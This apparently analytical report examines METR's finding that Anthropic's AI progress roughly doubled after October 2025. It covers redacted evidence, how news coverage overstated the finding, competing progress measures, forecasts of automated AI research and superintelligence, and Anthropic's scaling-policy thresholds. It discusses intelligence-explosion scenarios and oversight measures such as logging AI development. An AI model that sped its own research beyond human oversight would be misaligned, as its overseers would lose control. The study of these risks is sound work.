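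The assumed start date of the faster trend can matter even more. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, found that growth on Anthropic's index was 1.86 times its earlier rate if the new trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times if it began one model later, with Claude Opus 4.6. A trend that starts later contains fewer models, so one strong model can change its slope a lot. METR's estimate is less sensitive to this because it includes a full year of models after October 2025.

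According to Infobae, METR also cautions that Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period before then. If the company's normal pace was 20% faster than its pace during the baseline period, the 1.9 falls to about 1.6. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR's possible explanations, according to Bot Mutiny, are that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the earlier figures were too low, part of Anthropic's measured speedup isn't real. If competitors tune their models more, their inflated scores may have made the old pace look faster than it was, which would make 1.4 an underestimate.

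Anthropic reported a speedup of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical document that came with the model. METR added newer, unreleased models, which raised the estimate to 1.9. The Indian Express lists three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Including them makes sense because they show what Anthropic could do in October 2026, which its public releases lag behind. They also make a lasting change more plausible than a single jump at Claude Mythos.

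Adding unreleased models can create a false speedup if the models are dated inconsistently. Suppose a company gains 10 points every 12 months and releases each model 3 months after its staff get access to it. If an analyst dates the latest model from staff access and the previous one from public release, the last 10 points will seem to have taken 9 months, and the company will seem to be improving a third faster than it is. METR could avoid this because it knew when each model had become available to most employees, so it could date released and unreleased models the same way.

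The restriction to well-specified tasks is harder to overcome. The AECI measures work that is easy to check. We would expect the fastest gains on such work, because reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good results from bad. An acceleration on these tasks might therefore overstate the improvement in open-ended work. But METR also saw evidence that the index has sometimes understated growth in models' real-world effects, so the error could be in either direction.

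### From "faster" to "because of AI"

METR started with training compute. Anthropic uses more of it over time, which would raise its models' scores even without new methods. But if training compute grew as quickly before October 2025 as afterwards, it added about as many points a year in both periods and can't explain the difference between them. METR was "confident" that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. This is the best-supported step in the argument, because METR could look at Anthropic's own compute records. *Over eight months of progress in two* had raised the possibility that Anthropic trained Mythos with more compute than its usual trend would predict, and that the jump might therefore be temporary. METR's finding counts against this.

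METR ruled out only a change in how fast training compute was growing as the cause. Some news coverage overstated this finding. The Indian Express summarised it as "More compute is not the driver", and a subheading in Infobae says that the cause was more AI and "no más cómputo" (not more compute). The finding does not cover the compute used for experiments, and Tadepalli attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to growth in the compute it uses for research.

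METR guessed that AI, rather than hiring or other causes, accounted for a majority of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80%, but called this substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

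The timing complicates the case that AI is the cause. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role when the pace picked up in late 2025, and that AI became the main cause later. If so, the other causes must have faded as AI's effect grew. That could easily happen, since a new training method may bring a burst of progress that wears off while coding agents keep improving. But benchmark scores can't show whether the cause changed, because a one-point gain on the index looks the same whatever produced it. Testing METR's view requires other evidence, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI are among the redactions.

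Even if AI supplied 80% of the increase when Anthropic's pace doubled, it would make the company about 1.67 times as fast as it would otherwise be, not twice as fast. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, so the pace without AI would be 1.2, and 2 ÷ 1.2 is about 1.67. The table repeats this calculation for other speedups and shares.

| New pace ÷ old pace | AI caused half of the increase | AI caused 80% | AI caused all of it |
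|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.13 | 1.23 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.14 | 3 |

So given METR's stated doubts, the effect could be anywhere from slight to very large. The table also assumes that the old pace would have continued without the extra help from AI. If ideas were getting harder to find and Anthropic would otherwise have slowed down, the table understates AI's contribution.

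Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, calculates how much faster algorithms would have to improve if AI had doubled the pace of progress. Faster researchers don't make training compute grow any faster, so better algorithms have to provide the whole increase. They must improve 2.5 times as fast if they normally account for two thirds of progress (2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2), or 3 times as fast if they account for half. To allow for doubt about the speedup and AI's share of it, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

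Cotra then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally in research, so progress in algorithms rises with the square root of labour. Making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast would therefore take 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. Cotra raises this estimate to about 10 times because a company that speeds up also uses up its easy ideas sooner.

This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, a match Cotra finds surprisingly good. The match only weakly supports attributing the speedup to AI, because METR gives those polls little weight and the calculation could as easily have produced 4. The calculation is more useful as a test of that attribution. If an experiment showed that AI only doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, then under the same assumptions algorithms would improve about 1.4 times as fast, and AI couldn't be responsible for a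 doubling of overall progress.

Cotra also doubts that any amount of hiring could have given Anthropic such a large speedup. This is a good reply to the researcher who named hiring, provided the speedup is about 2. If it is closer to 1.3, hiring could explain much more of it.

### The redactions and Anthropic's reply

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose that material was missing and whether a conclusion depended on that material. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

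Thezvi takes METR to be implying that the secret case is stronger than the public one. METR is more cautious in its notice about the redactions. Although the hidden evidence persuaded most of the team, METR describes much of it as having "multiple plausible interpretations" and admits that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together.

The team had not expected a substantial acceleration and changed its mind, which is some reason to trust its judgement. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. That risk might make METR gentler with Anthropic, but it is hard to see why it would lead METR to exaggerate the speedup. Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious than METR's, and METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible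 that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Sam McCandlish replied for Anthropic on the day the assessment came out, in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He called the redactions a trade-off. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that helping other companies go faster would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks.

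His argument is reasonable for the methods behind the speedup but weaker for the measurements, since a company can publish how fast its algorithmic efficiency has grown without revealing its methods. Competitors would learn from such a figure that faster progress is possible, but they have already learned that from METR's public conclusion.

### How the claim changed in the retelling

METR's claim covers one company and one kind of task, and many reports left out at least the kind of task. The Indian Express labeled its summary "Pace of progress has doubled". Infobae's headline says that Anthropic's models now advance at twice their former speed. The Associated Press story that KSL ran begins by saying that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, and mentions well-specified tasks only further down. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated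 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) fits the limits into a headline by naming the company, the starting date and the measure (benchmark progress). The line below it says that METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause.

"Than a year ago" also differs from METR's baseline, which is the average pace over the 19 months from March 2024. Even Cotra describes that baseline as the previous twelve months. Suppose Anthropic gained points at a rate of 8 a year in the first half of those 19 months and 12 a year in the second half. The average is 10, so a new pace of 20 a year is twice the baseline but only 1.67 times the pace of a year ago.

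Specialists dropped other qualifications. Thezvi labels the range from 1.3 to 3 "CI", for confidence interval, although METR had only said that it wouldn't be surprised by a figure near either end. Thezvi also writes that there are no clear bottlenecks to further acceleration, but METR's finding covered only the next 12 months. METR's view had changed several times during the project, and it wasn't confident in its final assessment.

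### What other measures show

Other measures of AI progress disagree with the AECI about when the pace changed and by how much.

| Measure | When the pace changed | New pace ÷ old pace |
|---|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models | October 2025 | 1.9 |
| AECI, all developers' models | October 2025 | 1.4 |
| Three of Epoch AI's measures | Late 2024, with the first reasoning models | 2 to 3 |
| Epoch AI's fourth measure | No change found | 1 |
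| METR's time horizon, in doublings | Around 2024 | About 2 |
| Pretraining loss, OpenAI's models | Early 2026 | Very large, because the old pace was close to zero |

The change Epoch AI found on its three measures came when companies introduced reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Companies were also giving models more compute per question and relying more on reinforcement learning, so Epoch AI can't say which of these caused the change. AI agents were probably not the main cause. Anthropic didn't release even a preview of Claude Code until February 2025, and the experienced programmers in METR's trial that spring took longer when they used AI. The pace of the whole field seems to have doubled or more at least once before AI could do much of the research, so a doubling at Anthropic is not in itself a sign that AI caused it.

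Epoch AI based its fourth measure on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, and a single straight line fitted the results for the whole period. One benchmark is weak evidence about capabilities in general. But these problems resemble AI research more than most test questions do, so the result is a reason not to assume that a faster rise in an overall index means faster improvement at research.

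An industry's growth can also accelerate when no single company's does. Todd found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold, and the total accelerated mainly because Anthropic's share of it rose. The same thing can happen to an index that tracks the best model from any company, because its slope rises when a fast-improving company overtakes a slower one. METR's main estimate avoids this by tracking only Anthropic.

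### The time horizon and its ceiling

Growth in METR's time horizons seems to have sped up even more, from about threefold per year before 2024 to the tenfold per year that *METR Time Horizons* reported. In January 2026, one of the original paper's main authors wrote for METR that time horizons had risen about sixfold in the nine months since it came out. That is a doubling every three and a half months, or about elevenfold per year. The author also warned that many people overstate how precise these measurements are.

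*METR Time Horizons* predicted that the faster growth would end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of companies' compute. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can raise that share to 50%, a 50-fold increase on top of the growth in its total compute. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can grow little faster than the total, so progress should slow unless something else replaces the lost boost.

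Time horizons may no longer be precise enough for this to be a good test of whether AI has begun to drive progress. To measure a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can't do. Understanding AI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on the model's ability. As a result, nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

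As a simplified example, suppose a test has only five tasks that take people longer than 16 hours. A model that solves two of them has a 40% success rate on those tasks, and a model that solves three has 60%, so one lucky success can move a model from below 50% to above it. METR's curve also uses shorter tasks, but they provide little information about a model that solves nearly all of them.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models for METR and found that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. A ceiling on what tests can measure could hide a slowdown as easily as an acceleration.

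### The dispute over pretraining loss

OpenAI wants companies to share pretraining loss, a measure that shows no sign of nearing a limit and doesn't require anyone to choose which benchmarks to include. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki reports it as log-perplexity, where lower is better, and connects it with what models can do. He says that once OpenAI had a model at about 0.76, it began producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics.

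As thezvi reads OpenAI's own figures, GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Large improvements began with GPT-5.3 and continued through GPT-6.2 to an unreleased model. By this measure, OpenAI made almost no progress until the end of 2025 and then improved quickly. That change is hard to express as a speedup, because dividing by a rate close to zero gives a huge and unstable number. If the yearly improvement rose from 0.005 to 0.1, the speedup would be 20, but if the old rate were 0.01, it would be 10.

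Kaplan replied for Anthropic that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same pretraining loss but score 127 and 142.5 on the AECI. Someone who tracked only the loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models such as o1, one of the largest recent changes in model capabilities.

His example is a convincing objection to using pretraining loss as the only measure, but it doesn't make the AECI better for every purpose. Anthropic chooses what goes into the AECI and has not fully explained how it differs from Epoch AI's index. Pretraining loss would also reveal improvements in pretraining sooner, since a company could make large ones before its benchmark scores showed them.

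Comparing losses per token between companies can mislead, because companies split text into tokens, the pieces a model reads, in different ways. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one model splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0, and the first wrongly looks better. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes would solve this. Microsoft didn't have to, because it used the same tokens and test text as OpenAI. It reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

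GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and thezvi reports a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for this. Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it tested on only a small amount of text. Part of the apparent standstill might therefore come from the measurement, although thezvi doubts it.

A dated series of losses for Anthropic's models would help to explain the 1.9. If the losses began to fall faster around October 2025, better pretraining was probably part of the speedup. If they didn't, the gains must have come mostly from later stages of training, where a temporary boost from reinforcement learning is a credible alternative to AI as the cause. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, strongly suspects that METR saw the loss figures and that Anthropic redacted them. Thezvi wants Anthropic to publish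 them, but thinks securities law may make this difficult before 14 December, when the quiet period after the company's stock market debut ends.

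## How the pace of AI research is forecast

METR's assessment led several well-known forecasters to bring their dates forward in November 2026, some by years. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, had previously put the median at about 2030. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects it by 2030.

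These forecasts rely partly on the same source, METR's report. AI Futures Project says the report influenced it more than anything else, and Patel cites both the report and AI's progress in fields where a computer can check the answer. METR had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative, so neither AI Futures Project nor Patel could check it. Their agreement with METR therefore supports its conclusion less than it seems to.

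### Turning research years into calendar months

Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast for AI 2027 assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. For each later milestone, it estimates how long people would need to reach it without AI's help and with a fixed stock of chips. It then uses the progress multiplier to convert this human-only time into calendar time.

The first step is from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher. Otherwise, their median estimate was that the step would take 4 years of human-only research. They guessed that it would take about 2 years if the AI only needed new training tasks, and about 5 if it needed much more compute or a scientific advance. They put the multiplier at 5 when the step begins and 25 when it ends.

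At a constant multiplier of 5, four years of research would take almost ten months, and at 25 it would take about two. If the multiplier climbs from m₀ to m₁ by the same percentage for every equal amount of research, then H years of human-only research take

$$T = \frac{H\,(1/m_0 - 1/m_1)}{\ln(m_1/m_0)}$$

calendar years. With 4, 5 and 25, the answer is 0.4 years, or about five months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation gave a median of 0.3 years because it included the 15% chance that the step takes no time at all.

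The table applies the formula to their median figures for all three steps. A superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the company's best researcher as that person is above its median researcher. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over people at every cognitive task.

| Step to | Human-only years | Multiplier | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 0.4 |
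| Superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.3 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 |

The model thus fits 118 years of human research into about ten months. The full simulation gave a median of about a year, with an 80% range for the last milestone from June 2027 to after 2100. The range for the time humans alone would need for the last step was 2.4 to 1,000,000 years, so wide that this time is almost entirely unknown.

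Halving every multiplier would double the total time, and the multipliers depend heavily on how they are estimated. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the gains from changes such as wasting fewer experiments and giving the most urgent project all the chips. They multiplied these gains to get 5.8, then lowered the result to 5. The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher. They thought this was too high and relied instead on two survey-based methods, which gave 26 and 24. They acknowledged the problem, but they had no independent reason to trust the method for the first milestone and reject it for the second. If they had used 417 and kept the tenfold rise over the next step, that step would have taken about a week instead of three and a half months.

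### What the AI Futures Model changed

In December 2025, AI Futures Project published a new model that starts from the present instead of assuming when a superhuman coder arrives. In the model's three stages, AI automates coding, then acquires research taste, then improves itself without human researchers. The model estimates when AI will automate coding by extrapolating METR's time horizons to a length at which AI could plausibly replace a company's coders. It then adjusts that estimate for AI's help with research and for slower growth in compute and staff.

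With median settings, the group's old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and its new model predicted one in December 2031. About two of the five extra years came from assuming that AI helps less before it can do all the coding. Assuming slower growth in compute and staff added another year, and counting experiment compute as an input added one more. The last year came from revised estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow.

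Part of the delay came from correcting a mistake. The old model implied that if AI permanently doubled research productivity, algorithmic efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast. But if ideas keep getting harder to find, as in Jones's model of innovation, a single doubling of research effort raises the growth rate only temporarily. The old model also had a bug in how it estimated AI's help in the years before the superhuman coder. AI Futures Project says that improving the model changed its views more than new evidence did, so the delay revealed little about AI itself.

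Runaway acceleration is also less likely in the new model. In the old one, once AI had taken over the research, each doubling of its effect on research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before if only research taste is improving. The doublings got faster in 38% of the new model's simulations.

Small changes to an assumption can shift a forecast by years. Suppose AI has a time horizon of 5 hours today and would need a horizon of about 10,000 hours, or five working years, to replace a company's coders. That requires 11 doublings, which would take 44 months at 4 months each. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the total is 27 months. If each takes 10% more, it is 74 months. These cases are hard to tell apart with only a few years of noisy measurements.

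METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. Changing the one that controls whether doublings get easier could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has only 8 parameters, which makes it easier to see where its forecast comes from, though a simple model can leave out something important.

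Forecasters also adjust a model's results by hand. Lifland moved the December model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and data shortages. Kokotajlo's intuition pointed to earlier dates than the model did, but he mostly went with the model. *Q1 2026 timelines update* reports that his median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, AI Futures Project reported that its dates had become only slightly earlier, and the much larger revision followed in November.

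### Extending a trend

In a post that thezvi quotes, Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's own data on how much of its research AI does, rather than using milestones. He projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research would plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year.

Such a projection depends heavily on the curve used. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D in February 2026 and 26% in August. If the February figure was 1%, a straight line through the two points reaches 50% around February 2027 and 90% near the end of that year. An S-shaped curve, which is steepest in the middle, reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% around the end of January 2027. Growth at a constant percentage rate couldn't continue, because it would take the share past 100% by November 2026. Todd's dates are reasonable for a trend like this, but two points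 are too few to confirm them.

The end of the projection is weaker than the beginning. When Claude "leads" a task, a person still supervises it. Full automation would require the next level of Anthropic's scale, which no measured area had reached by August, so there is no trend to extend. Extending the average level instead would mean treating the levels as evenly spaced, which assumes that removing the last human supervision is about as hard as each earlier step, and nobody has shown this.

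A trend can also stop because people decide to stop it. When Anthropic published the data, it said it would expect the numbers to shift if companies coordinated to slow frontier development. If companies did so, Todd's dates could pass without the event, and we would learn little about whether the technical trend would otherwise have continued.

Sometimes a measure stops being reliable before the forecast that depends on it can be checked. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) cites Cotra's view that AI might reach time horizons of about 100 hours by the end of 2026. METR had warned in May that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Unless METR finds longer tasks, nobody will be able to tell whether the 100-hour forecast was right. Kokotajlo anticipated this problem in December 2025, when he wrote that he would rather extend a series of good coding uplift studies, repeated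 every six months, but that no such series existed.

### Asking a panel

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey about a threefold speedup in AI progress. They questioned eight experts and ten superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records on general forecasting questions. Five of the experts had a relevant higher degree or had done research in machine learning, and all eight had some experience of forecasting AI.

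The question was whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute counts both better algorithms and more computing power. If it grew tenfold a year in those six years, it grew a millionfold in total. The answer would then be yes only if it grew at least a millionfold in two years, an average of a thousandfold a year.

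The deadline makes this harder to achieve than it sounds, because the last two-year period that counts is 2027 and 2028 together. If progress in 2027 only matched the old pace, 2028 would have to bring five years' worth of progress at that pace. A threefold AI-driven speedup that began in January 2028 would not be enough, so forecasters who expected one could still have correctly answered no.

| Median probability of the threefold speedup | Experts | Superforecasters |
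|---|---|---|
| With no condition | 20% | 8% |
| If AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

METR concluded that seeing whether AI could do such projects would settle most of the disagreement. The medians do converge, but almost all the movement is among the superforecasters. A forecaster whose probability hardly changes either already expected the result or thinks it makes little difference. Group medians can also hide large movements in opposite directions, and one or two of the eight experts can change their median a lot.

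Experts and superforecasters both thought a threefold speedup unlikely, even if AI beat people at day-long research tasks. That condition changed their forecasts little, because many of them expected AI to meet it by 2027 anyway. The experts thought the speedup more likely than not only if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical even then.

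The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling of the world's energy consumption in one year. The experts' median forecast was over 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap didn't close even when both groups assumed a threefold or tenfold speedup. Their written explanations suggest this was partly because the experts generally took a threefold speedup to mean that AI could do almost everything, while the superforecasters were divided on this.

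Scoring the main forecast will also take judgement. Someone will have to estimate how well a team could have adapted older algorithms to more computing power in about three months. The definition also relies on a hypothetical panel to judge when two models are equally valuable, because no single benchmark covers models so far apart in ability. METR's later estimate of a doubling at Anthropic can't be used to measure progress towards the survey's tripling, because it used a different measure and compared Anthropic with its pace from March 2024 onwards, whereas the survey's baseline ends at the beginning of 2024.

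### Similar dates, different events

Clark's forecast is a personal judgement based on public benchmarks for separate parts of AI research. On one of these, reproducing a paper's results, the best score rose from about 21.5% to 95.5% in 15 months. He concluded that AI can already automate much of AI engineering, perhaps all of it. He was less sure about research that needs original ideas, which is why he put the probability at only 30% for 2027 and about 60% for the end of 2028.

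Clark's forecast allows an early check because he gives a 30% chance that AI can build its successor by the end of 2027 and a 60% chance by the end of 2028. If AI can't do this by the end of 2027 and Clark has learned nothing else, his forecast for the end of 2028 should fall from 60% to 43%. That is the 30% chance that AI first succeeds in 2028 divided by the 70% chance that it doesn't succeed earlier. Clark also wrote that failure by the end of 2028 would reveal "some fundamental deficiency" in current methods. This seems too strong, since a 60% forecast should fail 40% of the time, and companies might also have slowed down or run short of chips.

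Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, sounds much more sceptical. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) summarised Erdil's view as about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, with a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. In the conversation, Erdil put the chance of a software-only singularity over the next three years at 10–20%. In that scenario, better AI speeds up research on a fixed pool of compute, and he described the result as something like ten years of progress in six months.

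| Forecaster | Event | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, in his essay | An AI that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor" | End of 2028 | Over 60% |
| Clark, to Axios | An AI that makes a better version of itself "completely autonomously" | End of 2028 | "More likely than not" |
| Erdil, in Patel's summary | An explosion that produces "AIs more competent than any human expert" | Before 2029 | About 20% |
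| Kokotajlo, in Patel's summary | The same | Before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Erdil, in conversation | A "software-only singularity" | Within three years | 10–20% |
| Erdil, in Patel's summary | "Full automation" | 2040 | 50% |
| METR's experts | Six years' growth in effective compute within two years | Before 2029 | 20% |

One person could believe both Clark's 60% and Erdil's 20% if they thought that an AI able to build its successor leads to an explosion by the deadline in one case out of three. In the other cases, the successors might be too slow, too expensive or only slightly better than the models that built them. METR's experts and Erdil both give 20%, but for different events. Companies could bring about the experts' event by spending much more on chips, without any help from AI.

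Clark and Erdil probably disagree, though these numbers don't directly show it. Patel's summary doesn't specify what "full automation" covers. If it means AI research, a median of 2040 is hard to reconcile with Clark's forecast. If it means the whole economy, Clark could accept that median, since AI might take over research long before it could do every other job. But Erdil and Matthew Barnett have argued that an AI able to do a researcher's whole job could also do most others. Someone who holds that view and expects full automation around 2040 would struggle to accept a 60% chance of Clark's event by 2028, unless they thought businesses would take a decade to adopt the technology.

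Patel compared Kokotajlo's and Erdil's probabilities for the same event and date, so the difference between them is clearly a disagreement. Erdil said they differed mainly in how much they believed in a software-only singularity, and that the evidence was too weak to give it a high probability. Kokotajlo thought companies were slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot. They agreed that the gap between 20% and 50% mattered less than the need for a plan.

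### Scoring the forecasts

According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, while METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This difference doesn't by itself show that the forecast was wrong, because METR's figure includes every cause of faster progress, while Greenblatt's earlier estimates were of how much AI itself was speeding things up.

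If Greenblatt meant AI's effect on progress as a whole, only the part of the doubling that AI caused should be counted. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase, which would make Anthropic about 1.67 times as fast as it would be without AI's extra help, still well above 1.3. If the overall speedup were only 1.3, the low end of what METR thought plausible, AI's effect would be 1.23, which is within Greenblatt's range.

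Whether the forecast was right also depends on the period and the company. METR's figure is for October, when AI's effect was probably larger than in the spring. If the effect rose steadily from 1.1 in January to 1.67 in October, it averaged about 1.4 over those months. METR estimated an overall speedup of 1.4 for all developers together, and if AI caused 80% of that increase as well, its effect was 1.3. Greenblatt's forecast was therefore probably too low for Anthropic in October but could be about right for the whole field in 2026.

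Greenblatt also underestimated individual models. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt cites a run of surprises as a reason to expect faster progress. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were both significantly better than expected, and then Claude Opus 4.6 was better than expected again. Several surprises in the same direction suggest that the forecasting method is at fault, though any one of them could be luck.

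Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that benchmark trends would more likely than not slow down within a year or two. They sped up instead. According to thezvi, Kokotajlo had given a speedup like this about a 4% chance. Events with a 4% chance do happen, so this doesn't refute his method, but it does count, at least for 2026, against his argument that progress would slow as reinforcement learning took up more of companies' compute.

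AI Futures Project now says that, if METR is right, AI's acceleration of research is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. This comparison also needs a conversion, because the scenario's multipliers apply only to algorithmic progress. Suppose the old pace was 1, with two thirds of it from algorithms and one third from training compute. If the pace is now 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, algorithms contribute 1.67 with AI's help and would contribute 0.87 without it, so the multiplier is about 1.9. If the pace is instead 1.3 or 3, METR's lower and upper figures, the multiplier is about 1.3 or 2.5. The scenario's multiplier is 5 when the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, so even a multiplier of 2.5 would have to double in five months to stay on schedule.

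## Thresholds in company policies and proposed laws

The leading AI companies have written claims about acceleration into their safety policies as thresholds, which are levels of capability or speed at which the company promises extra precautions. For example, a company that decides its own research has doubled in speed may have to accept outside review or delay a model. Some members of Congress want to go further and make certain kinds of AI illegal. Under either a policy or a law, somebody has to decide whether the threshold has been reached, and the answer can depend on the wording as much as on the evidence.

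### Anthropic's doubling test

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Under the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic can cross the threshold for automated AI R&D in two ways. One is replacement: its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

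- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
- It is plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from automating research or engineering, as opposed to hiring, compute or general productivity.
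- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

The first condition combines a baseline with a counterfactual and requires Anthropic to double the higher of the two. Suppose Anthropic's fastest pace without AI was 10 points a year on some index. If it has bought so many chips that it would expect 13 points this year even without AI, it has to reach 26 to cross the threshold. If ideas have become so hard to find that it would expect only 7, it still has to reach 20, so an AI that doubled the pace from 7 to 14 would not be enough.

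A footnote defines "double". If compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is 9-fold, and doubling the rate of progress means a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. If compute still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three triplings instead of one. With the exponents on labour used earlier, 0.4 and 0.55, research labour would have to become about 16 or 7 times as effective, respectively. Anthropic's researchers could therefore each get four times as much done without bringing the company near the threshold.

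An earlier version was less clear. It referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which Anthropic (2026) acknowledged could be read as doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant progress in capabilities, and called the change minor. The old wording does fit the capabilities reading better. But under the productivity reading, Anthropic would probably have been over the threshold already, since its research staff had reported a fourfold productivity gain in March.

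The present wording still doesn't specify an index for "aggregate capabilities". It requires the baseline to cover three model generations but doesn't specify how long the doubled rate has to last, so Anthropic could count one exceptional model as a doubling or dismiss it as a fluke. It also gives no time horizon for "expect". If the pace is 1.9 times the baseline and rising, a company that expects the rise to continue arguably expects a doubling too.

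### What crossing the threshold would change

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, currently Sam McCandlish, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to keep the company to its mission. If they justify going ahead mainly by arguing that competitors pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must also approve.

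The clearest new duty applies only after Anthropic decides that a model crosses the threshold. Anthropic must then have an outside reviewer examine any risk report on that model whose public version omits information important for judging the risk. The reviewer gets a version with only legally necessary redactions.

Most of the other consequences are less binding. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic commits to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, such as logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for problems. Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as public goals rather than hard commitments. The company also recommends much stricter measures for the whole industry, including controls that would stop even a company's own chief executive from misusing its models, but it doesn't promise to adopt them alone.

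Anthropic makes one stronger promise. If it has or will soon have a model over the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. A company in a close race will seldom have such evidence, so this promise would rarely apply.

Anthropic justifies these limits by arguing that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones might set the pace. Thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the result "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change it at any time. Both points seem right. Anthropic has also changed one of its thresholds, which until February 2026 was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't meet this threshold,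 but that ruling that out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, and the new test concerns its entire research staff.

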